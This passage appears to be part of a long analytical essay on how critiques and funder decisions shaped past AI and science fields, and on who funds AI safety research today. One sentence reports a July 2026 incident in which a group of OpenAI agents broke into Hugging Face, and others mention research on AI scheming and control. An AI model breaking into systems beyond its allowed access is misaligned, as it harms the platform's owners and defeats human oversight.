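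Terrace saw similar prompting in films of Washoe, so he criticized other projects as well as his own. Defenders of those projects objected that Nim had been a poor test. He had about 60 teachers in less than four years, and many of his lessons took place in a small, bare classroom.

Nobody had commissioned the paper, and Terrace had no control over other people's grants. The paper was persuasive because he was giving up a result he had wanted. Researchers did find it harder to get money for ape-language work in the 1980s, and people often blame the paper. But Terrace's own project had already ended in 1977, when its funds ran out. Apes are also expensive to keep, and adult chimpanzees are dangerous.

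Some funding continued. The National Institutes of Health still supported Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh in Georgia, and private donors paid for the care of Koko, a signing gorilla, until her death in 2018. Savage-Rumbaugh began studying what apes could understand, which was more a new line of research than a recovery of the old one. In a study published in 1993, a bonobo named Kanzi responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. People still often cite the episode as a warning, and in 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared it with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend.

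### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked largely for the Air Force, hired Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, as a consultant to look at AI. Newell and Simon had done some of their most famous early work at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy and suggested that by its researchers' standards, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He argued that quick success on easy problems had led them to expect the hard ones to follow.

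He thought people depend on an unspoken sense of what matters in a situation, which programmers could not write down as rules. A good chess player, for instance, notices a weak spot on the board before working through any moves. A program without this sense had to search through the possibilities.

AI researchers scorned Dreyfus's critique. A chess program written at MIT beat him in 1967, and Papert published a long rebuttal the next year. ARPA kept funding their laboratories, and SIGART's membership was growing quickly by the time Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Expert systems later failed on cases outside their rules, much as his argument would suggest. He was right about an important weakness of symbolic AI, but his critique did not end the field's funding in the 1960s.

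Several things may have protected the field's funding. ARPA did not ask its favored laboratories for specific results, so a failed prediction did not break an agreement. The same laboratories were also helping to develop time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once and which ARPA valued for its own sake. Dreyfus's argument was philosophical and gave officials no test for comparing projects.

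ARPA cut support for a few leading laboratories in the mid-1970s. The demand for military relevance explains those cuts better than Dreyfus's critique does, although the cuts could be attributed to him if we allow ten years for a critique to take effect. Most fields will have both a critic and a bad budget within ten years, so the timing is weak evidence that his critique caused the cuts.

### Why a list of collapses is not enough

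ALPAC, Pierce, Lighthill and Terrace are famous largely because funding became scarce after they published. Few people outside the history of computing remember Mortimer Taube, who attacked AI and machine translation in a 1961 book without stopping either. A list of only the critiques that preceded cuts leaves out people like him, so it cannot show how often critiques lead to cuts. It also leaves out fields that lost funding without a famous critique.

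Suppose there are 200 fields, 40 of them with a famous critic, and the critics have no effect at all.

| | Lost most of its funding | Kept its funding |
|---|---|---|
| Famous critique | 4 | 36 |
| No famous critique | 16 | 144 |

Suppose one field in ten loses its funding whether or not it has a critic. A writer who looks only for critiques followed by collapse could still find four good examples and no exceptions. To measure the effect of critiques, you would need to count how many fields kept or lost their funding, both among those that were critiqued and among those that weren't. You would also need to compare fields that had been equally successful beforehand, because disappointing results attract critics and discourage funders.

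Adding Dreyfus does not solve this problem, because he is also famous and was not chosen at random. But his case shows that a field can survive a sharp and partly correct attack. The remaining differences between the cases can suggest what to look for, but five cases are too few to prove much.

### Does it matter who the critic works for?

The cases suggest that a critique moves money when its author works for the funder, advises it or controls the budget.

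| Critique | Author's position | Main funders | Decline already under way? | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Committee set up by the funders | Three federal agencies | Yes | Most federal support ended, though some projects lasted into the 1970s |
| Pierce, 1969 | Senior manager at Bell Labs | Companies and government | Unclear | Bell Labs stopped for some years, while ARPA and IBM began new work |
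| Lighthill, 1973 | Reviewer chosen by the funder | One research council | Laboratory in trouble, funder worried about costs | Support for basic research soon dried up |
| Terrace, 1979 | Researcher in the field | Government, foundations and donors | His own project had ended | Grants became scarcer, but some continued |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Philosopher and former RAND consultant | Mostly ARPA | No | ARPA continued to pay |

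Pierce's letter is the best evidence for this idea because different funders acted differently after the same critique. Speech recognition research stopped where Pierce was in charge, but ARPA soon started its own program. ALPAC and Lighthill also fit, since both reported to their field's main funder and neither field had another large funder in the same country.

Terrace fits less well, since he had no authority over anyone's budget. He was influential because a researcher who rejects his own result is hard to dismiss. Chomsky also fits less well, because he influenced the field by persuading researchers rather than by controlling money. In 1957 he argued that statistical models could not tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one if neither had occurred before. According to Liberman, the statistical approach to language was largely forgotten by 1972, partly because of this argument.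 Later work showed that the argument was wrong as a general claim.

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel also had connections to sponsors. RAND had paid for Dreyfus's review, and Bar-Hillel had written for ONR. The idea that such connections matter remains plausible only if the critic has influence with the field's main funder and that funder is ready to act. Even then, funders can ignore advice they have asked for. DARPA, for example, started its neural network program at less than half the rate its own 1988 study had recommended.

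Official critics may also seem powerful because a funder that has already decided to cut can ask for a review to justify the decision. The review is then an early sign of the cut, and its arguments may have little effect. Haigh's account of Lighthill is close to this, and the agencies behind ALPAC were worried about machine translation before they appointed the committee. The evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations. It is also more limited than it looks, because Pierce wrote one of the critiques and chaired the committee behind another.

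*Perceptrons* fits this pattern only partly. No funder asked for the book, and Minsky and Papert had influence at ARPA but no control over Rosenblatt's grants from ONR. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT before he funded it. He later returned there to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded program that included Minsky's AI group, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. With that history, he would naturally have taken Minsky's opinion seriously.

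This closeness could have made it harder to get ARPA money for larger perceptrons, as Rosen's experience at SRI suggests, but it does not explain why ONR lost interest. Pierce is the closest comparison because he too had influence over only part of the money, though he could order work to stop, while Minsky could only advise against it. Minsky and Papert also stood to gain in a way Pierce and Lighthill did not, because their own laboratory was competing for ARPA's support.

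## What statistical studies show about discredited results and funding shocks

Economists have compared fields affected by retracted papers, the early deaths of eminent scientists or sudden funding cuts with similar fields that were unaffected. Most of their evidence comes from biomedical research, which has unusually good publication records and, in the United States, one dominant funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

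### Retracted papers and their neighbors

A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it, often because the results are wrong or invented. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied what happened to other people's work on the same topics as 1,104 retracted biomedical papers. They used subject keywords to find about 60,000 related papers, none of which shared an author with the retracted one. They compared these with 110,000 papers printed next to them in the same journal issues.

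The economists then compared how citations changed in the two groups. Suppose the related papers go from 10 citations a year to 8 after a retraction, while their neighbors go from 10 to 8.5. Most of the drop is ordinary aging, and only the remaining gap of about 6 percent is attributed to the retraction. The actual gap was 5.7 percent. The retracted papers themselves lost 69 percent of their citations.

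The effect depended on why the journal had retracted the paper.

| Reason for the retraction | Citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Results still sound (such as plagiarism or a publisher's error) | No clear change |
| Results in doubt (such as a failed replication) | Down 8.7% |
| Results invalid | Down 6.2% |
| Results invalid because of deliberate deception | Down 7.8% |
| Results invalid because of an honest mistake | No fall |

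An honest mistake can make a result just as false as fraud can, so scientists responding only to what they had learned about the topic should have responded to both. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that academics also avoid topics with a bad reputation. In support of this, academic authors cited the related papers about 5 percent less, while authors at companies, who presumably worry less about their academic standing, hardly changed their citations. Fraud may also make people suspect more fraud in related work, so reputation is not the only possible explanation.

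Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that after a scientist had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 percent.

The retraction study also reports effects much larger than the 6 percent loss of citations, which is very small compared with an AI winter. When a retracted paper's results were invalid, the number of new papers on its topic fell by about 27 percent relative to control topics. The number of NIH grants fell by 68 percent and the grant money by 74 percent, with no sign of recovery.

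These topics were tiny, though, averaging about four papers a year, so a researcher could leave one without changing fields. The economists also had no list of NIH grants by topic. They counted a grant only if it led to a paper on the topic within three years, so a drop in papers also lowered their count of grants. If measured funding fell in proportion to papers, that would explain a fall of 27 percent but not 74 percent, so some of the loss was probably real. But the study cannot show where the money went, and the wider field lost no funding if a laboratory moved to a neighboring topic and kept its grant.

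None of these categories matches *Perceptrons* well. Minsky and Papert did not show that Rosenblatt had published false results, and his convergence theorem still holds. The nearest categories are sound results and honest mistakes, and citations did not drop in either case. The evidence about reputation is more relevant, because the researcher who warned Nils Nilsson off SRI's neural network project in 1961 had a similar worry, though nobody had accused the project of fraud.

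### When an eminent scientist dies early

Rosenblatt's death in 1971 is another possible reason American neural network research stayed small. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The economists compared 3,076 narrow topics these scientists had worked on with 31,142 similar topics whose leading scientists were still alive.

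After the scientist died, former co-authors published about 21 percent fewer papers on the topic, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. These counts exclude the scientist's own papers. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the earlier papers, so the total did not fall. It rose by an estimated 5 percent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

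Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work on the topic, and these papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 percent for citations rose by 38 percent. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13 percent after the death of a scientist in the more heavily cited half, but by only about 4 percent after the death of one in the less cited half.

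Only three of the 452 dead scientists had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, so they could rarely have refused anyone money themselves. But their former co-authors may have had some influence. In topics that had lost a heavily cited scientist, non-collaborators' output rose by 14 percent if none of the scientist's former co-authors had recently sat on a panel, and showed no clear rise if one had. This correlation may not be causal, because topics with co-authors on panels may differ in other ways.

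So a field can lose a leader without shrinking, and Rosenblatt's death would probably not have ended a healthy field. But the biomedical topics in this study had plenty of trained outsiders nearby and a funder willing to pay them. By 1971, Widrow's group and SRI had left neural networks, and ARPA was backing symbolic AI. Rosenblatt's death may therefore have harmed his field more than a typical death in the study did. The economists warn against applying their results to sciences that are organized differently.

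### Why a plateau can hurt

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress nearly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. It then kept the budget almost flat, and by 2007 inflation had left real spending 6.6 percent below its 2004 level. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used this history to warn against doing the same for physics and engineering.

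They borrowed a model that economists use for factories and machines. Write K for the number of paid research positions, g for the yearly growth rate and d for the share of researchers who leave each year. A growing field has to fill the new positions and replace the people who left, so the number of openings is

(g + d)K.

When growth stops, g drops to zero and only dK openings remain. If g was 20 percent and d is 5 percent, openings fall by four-fifths even without a budget cut.

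Suppose a field with these rates starts with 1,000 positions, and training takes two years. Laboratories take on just enough trainees to fill the openings they expect if growth continues. After three years, funding levels off.

| Year | Positions | Openings | People looking for one | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 360 | 360 | 100% |
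| 4 (flat) | 1,728 | 86 | 432 | 20% |
| 5 (flat) | 1,728 | 86 | 864 | 10% |

The 432 people looking for a position in year 4 started training when the field was still growing. The 346 who don't find one try again in year 5, alongside 518 new trainees. If inflation raises the cost of each position by 3 percent in year 4 and the budget does not rise, the field can afford only 1,678 positions, which leaves about 36 openings instead of 86.

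The NIH figures show a milder version of this. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new projects under its main grant for individual researchers rose from 18,738 to 22,150, while awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612. The success rate dropped from 24.2 percent to 16.3 percent. Some of the extra applications were resubmissions. The average award took 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.0 in 2006, so researchers were spending more of their time on proposals.

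Young researchers were especially vulnerable. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates), but the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. When the money leveled off, those postdocs competed for few permanent jobs. Among applicants who had never held one of these grants, the success rate fell from 20.5 percent in 2003 to 14.7 percent in 2006.

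Freeman and Van Reenen had no comparison group and admit they cannot say what would have happened without the doubling. Some of the trouble began before it, since the number of postdocs had been growing quickly from the early 1980s. The squeeze made careers harder, but American biomedical research was still far better funded in 2007 than in 1998.

The slowdown in American science funding after 1965 may have squeezed Rosenblatt in the same way. AI safety research, whose budgets have also grown quickly, would face the same pressure if its funders merely stopped increasing their grants.

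### Sudden cuts

The best evidence on funding cuts comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Babina, He and colleagues. The paper uses records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and links everyone paid by those grants to patents, biomedical publications and tax records.

They looked for federal research programs whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a single year and later recovered. To avoid programs already in trouble, they required that funding had not changed sharply in the two years before the cut. They found 61 such programs and compared them with 210 that had never had a cut that large. About 1,300 people had received more than half their funding from a program that was later cut, compared with 16,700 in the control group.

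| Outcome for affected researchers | Change relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Their own federal funding | Down 28% |
| Their total funding | Down 14% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |
| Chance of being named on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |

The programs' budgets recovered in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower. Even a short interruption led some people to find other work or other sponsors. Researchers who had recently won an award were largely unaffected, presumably because they did not need new money during the bad year.

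Private funding replaced part of the loss but changed what the researchers produced. The missing publications tended to be basic research and heavily cited. The additional patents tended to be less influential and more often belonged to private companies. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or sell their results, while companies often claim ownership of what they pay for.

Affected and unaffected researchers had similar funding trends before the cuts, and the programs recovered afterward. Both facts suggest that the cuts came from budget politics, not a loss of scientific promise. But the estimate for publications is noisy and covers only biomedical journals. The study also doesn't show what happens when a whole field permanently loses its main funder. That would probably do more harm, because researchers could neither wait for the program to recover nor turn to a similar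 one.

More recent cuts may eventually provide better evidence. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants in early 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. The cuts affected every region and type of institution. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) adds that the team found another 1,534 grants frozen partway through, and that women and early-career researchers were disproportionately affected.

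These figures describe who lost money but don't measure what happened to the research. Oliveira is now turning to the long-term effects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest*. Papers can take years to appear, so counting them early could easily miss much of the damage.

### Refutation or decisions by funders?

The evidence that funders' decisions cause large falls in research is stronger than the evidence that refutations do. Babina and colleagues show that people published less and left universities after cuts that apparently had nothing to do with the quality of their work. The only large estimates of the effect of refutation come from tiny topics and rely on retractions that mostly involved fraud. Even in those topics, grant money fell more than publications did, so discredited results may do much of their damage by changing what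 funders will pay for or what researchers dare to propose.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the idea that critiques matter, because Babina's team deliberately chose very large cuts, while a typical retraction removes one paper out of many. A study of only the most devastating critiques might find larger effects. A study of honest refutations of a field's main method would be especially useful, since that is closer to what people say *Perceptrons* did.

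These studies also do not measure how often a critique persuades a funder to cut. Charles Rosen's account of having to win over people at ARPA who disliked perceptrons concerns this kind of persuasion. If it is common, a critique could cause a large fall by influencing the funder's decision, even though that decision is the immediate cause.

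## Who pays for AI safety research

If funders' decisions harm a field more than refutations do, it matters a great deal who funds AI safety research. The money comes from philanthropists, companies that build AI models, and governments. Philanthropic money is the easiest to trace because several large donors publish their grants. AI companies say little about what they spend on in-house research, and government money is spread across many agencies.

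### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is much larger than any other philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is its largest funding partner. The estimates below come from the November 1 version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs an online donation platform and is itself a small funder.

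| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Moskovitz, Tuna and some other donors | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | Not published | $100M |
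| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds with several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent needs | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | | $17M | $53M |
| Total | | $566M | $1,852M |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide 54 percent in 2026. Its giving will more than double, but its share will fall because the other funders together expect to give more than five times as much as in 2025.

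Manifund calls many of its numbers "best guesses", so these shares are rough. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. With that figure, Coefficient Giving's share would be 69 percent.

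The forecasts for 2026 are less reliable. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it hadn't published a list of them by November 1. That program also covers defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. If you leave the OpenAI Foundation out, Coefficient Giving's expected share rises to 62 percent.

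Some money also appears twice in the table. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that is also one of the five smaller funders. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If we add those two contributions to Coefficient Giving's billion, the share is about 56 percent.

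Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. At least some of that outside money went to global health, so the couple probably pay for most of the AI safety grants.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. After growth this fast, even a flat budget in 2027 could cause the kind of squeeze that followed the doubling of the NIH budget, though Coefficient Giving's many multi-year grants would delay the squeeze.

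### Groups that depend on one funder

Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. The $160 million is about as much as all the other funders in the table gave in 2025. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is its "sole funder to start", though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

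The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Charles Rosen's group at SRI took at least a year and a half to persuade ARPA to fund its robot project. Coefficient Giving has deliberately sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they have goals of their own.

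A group with many donors can still depend on one of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, names nine donors in *Funders*. The stated amounts add up to $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96 percent, came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the stated amounts leave out small donations and paid work for clients such as Google DeepMind and the British government. Even so, none of the other eight donors has given nearly enough to replace Coefficient Giving.

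FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that varied funding will help it survive changes in the funding environment. It names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. These sources overlap, since Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI may depend much less on one donor than Epoch does, but that can't be confirmed because FAR.AI doesn't say how much each supporter gave.

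Rosenblatt also had one main backer, the Office of Naval Research. When he wanted a bigger machine, he could not find another, because the only agency with enough money preferred symbolic AI. Resolution and Epoch would have similar trouble if Coefficient Giving turned them down. But the perceptron was a small part of the Navy's science budget, and the Navy could drop it and still carry out its mission. Coefficient Giving took an interest in AI safety about ten years ago, when few other donors did, and the field now accounts for roughly half of the $2 billion it expects to give away this year. Its support looks more like ARPA's support for symbolic AI, which lasted more than a decade, until ARPA's own priorities changed.

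### Companies and governments

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated the number of safety staff at four leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

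It is unclear which jobs she included. Someone who studies alignment and someone who removes abusive users could both count as safety staff, but only the first does AI safety research. But a count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety. The figure is nine months old, and the industry hires quickly.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as governance, up from 400 in 2022. These numbers may include some of the people Olson counted, so adding them to hers could count some people twice.

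The companies' spending is harder to estimate than the size of their staff. If each of the 373 people cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the four companies would spend about $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Large experiments could make the true figure much higher. The companies may therefore spend as much on safety research as philanthropists do, or more, and leaving them out of a list of funders makes Coefficient Giving look more dominant than it is.

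Companies give much less to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023, has had a little over $10 million in total, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised Britain computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. This commitment is much bigger, but researchers can't use computing to pay salaries.

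Government money is the hardest to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent research, with part of the money coming from companies and philanthropists. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays for university research on interpretability and control. Its latest awards are worth about $1.5 million each for one year, roughly a hundredth of Resolution's grant.

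These programs are only part of what governments spend, because the government institutes also employ their own researchers to test models. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said he thinks the institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He also argued that philanthropy has to build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

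### Why counting donors misleads

Having more donors makes a field safer only if they don't all lose money at the same time. Suppose n donors give equal amounts on average, and their giving varies by the same amount from year to year. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their giving varies independently and 1 if it rises and falls in perfect step. The total is then as steady as it would be with

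n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent donors. Ten donors with ρ = 0 count as ten. With ρ = 0.5 they count as fewer than two, and with ρ = 0.8 they count as about 1.2.

We don't know the value of ρ for AI safety donors, but a growing share of their wealth is in AI company stock, which should raise ρ.

- **The OpenAI Foundation** owns 26 percent of OpenAI, according to Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.
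- **Moskovitz** was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. The New York Times expected his stake to be worth billions when Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, in an article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The rest of his fortune came largely from Facebook, whose parent company Meta also builds AI models.
- **Anthropic's seven founders** have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. At the listing price that is $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.
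- **Anthropic itself** plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the fund's shares would be worth about $75 billion.
- **Anthropic's employees** have also promised large donations. The company matched some early employees' gifts at three to one, and it says about half its staff take part in donation matching.

The value of these promises depends on Anthropic's share price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at about $38 billion. By November they were worth almost three times as much, and they could shrink just as quickly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Several Anthropic leaders have also signed a separate public pledge to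 give at least 10 percent of their income to charity, but Transformer notes that it isn't legally binding.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic has said its fund might address AI's effects on jobs, and it intends to keep its own safety and interpretability research in-house. Founders and employees may prefer to give to global health, animal welfare or politics.

The best-known forecast of new American giving is about $40 billion a year. It comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, though people often attribute it to Coefficient Giving because Berger repeated it to Smith. Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10 percent of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The figure covers all causes, and Berger said they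 had "basically no idea" what the future would bring. Still, if AI safety received 5 percent of $40 billion, that would be $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's total for all philanthropic funders in 2026.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze a July 2026 incident in which a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, Redwood Research, was independent of OpenAI but relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If new AI wealth pays for more of this work, a fall in AI share prices could weaken both the companies and their outside critics.

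Some organizations have rules to protect their independence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Astralis takes none from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so they don't profit from the policies they fund. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but don't protect a group whose donors own AI shares through ordinary investments.

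The correlation may also be useful. Epoch AI invests part of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects any gains to come "in scenarios when our work matters most". This makes sense if share prices rise when AI becomes more powerful and fall when it disappoints. It works badly if prices fall because borrowing has become expensive or competition has cut profits, while the models keep improving. Donors would then have less to give, and companies would be under pressure to cut in-house research while it was still needed. Government funding depends much less directly on AI share prices, so it could do the most to steady the field if it were large enough.

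### One large funder or several?

Some donor advisers would prefer a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving than for Coefficient Giving to double in size. At present, one program officer's decision can determine whether an organization survives. Organizations also plan around what the funder will like, so its blind spots affect which projects they propose. A scandal or financial loss at the funder would hurt nearly everyone at once. Staff who assess $100 million grants may also not be the right people to assess $100,000 grants, which need faster decisions and can tolerate more risk. Coefficient Giving has partly dealt with this last problem by handing its career-transition program to BlueDot.

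In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving argued that new donors could support groups that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund, and could form a broader coalition behind AI safety. It estimated that $1 million given to the opportunities it recommends to outside donors would typically do as much good as an extra $2–5 million spent by Good Ventures on AI safety. Coefficient Giving made this estimate in a post meant to attract donors, before its own giving grew so much in 2026. But the reason behind it is plausible, since a grantee may need money from someone other than Moskovitz for political or reputational reasons.

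New donors don't necessarily bring new opinions. Coefficient Giving invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to donate through its funds. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warned that Anthropic's employees won't correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots if they let it decide where their donations go. Many of these employees already share Coefficient Giving's outlook. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer expects groups that test models or do alignment research to receive much more of the employees' money than PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems.

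The scarcity of skilled grantmakers is also a practical argument for having one large, expert funder. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check good projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has a reason to stress the shortage, but Manifund's staff estimates support the point. Coefficient Giving has about 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff at the funders on Manifund's list, while the OpenAI Foundation has three named people to handle an expected $250 million. A second large funder would probably have to hire away some of the same specialists.

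More funders also mean more chances for a harmful project to find a backer, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder decides independently and can pay for a project alone, and each mistakenly rejects 30 percent of good projects and approves 10 percent of harmful ones.

| Number of funders | Chance that a good project gets no money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
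|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

In this example, going from one funder to two rescues many good projects, and going from two to five mostly adds harmful ones. The right number depends on how much damage a bad AI safety project can do, for instance by publishing a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build. Funders can reduce the risk by sharing their assessments before they decide, though they may then all make the same mistakes.

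The table also assumes that the funders disagree. If a second funder hires people with the same background who reach the same verdicts, neither percentage changes much. Such a funder would still protect grantees against a scandal at Coefficient Giving, but not much against a fall in the market if its wealth were also in AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation is the only other funder on Manifund's list with large enough assets, which are mostly shares in one AI company. Astralis has many donors, none dominant, and takes no money from AI companies, but it expects to give only a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving in 2026.

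## Published critiques of AI safety research, and what followed

A critic can damage a field by persuading only a few people when one donor supplies more than half of its philanthropic money. Since 2025, critics have attacked a leading method for looking inside AI models, the evidence that models scheme, the premise that advanced AI could escape human control, and the people who fund the research.

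### Sparse autoencoders lose to a simpler tool

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal parts. Early researchers studied individual neurons and found many that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

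A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Let x be the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state at one point in a text. The autoencoder rewrites it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalizes active features, so only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero at any moment. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept that a person could recognize.

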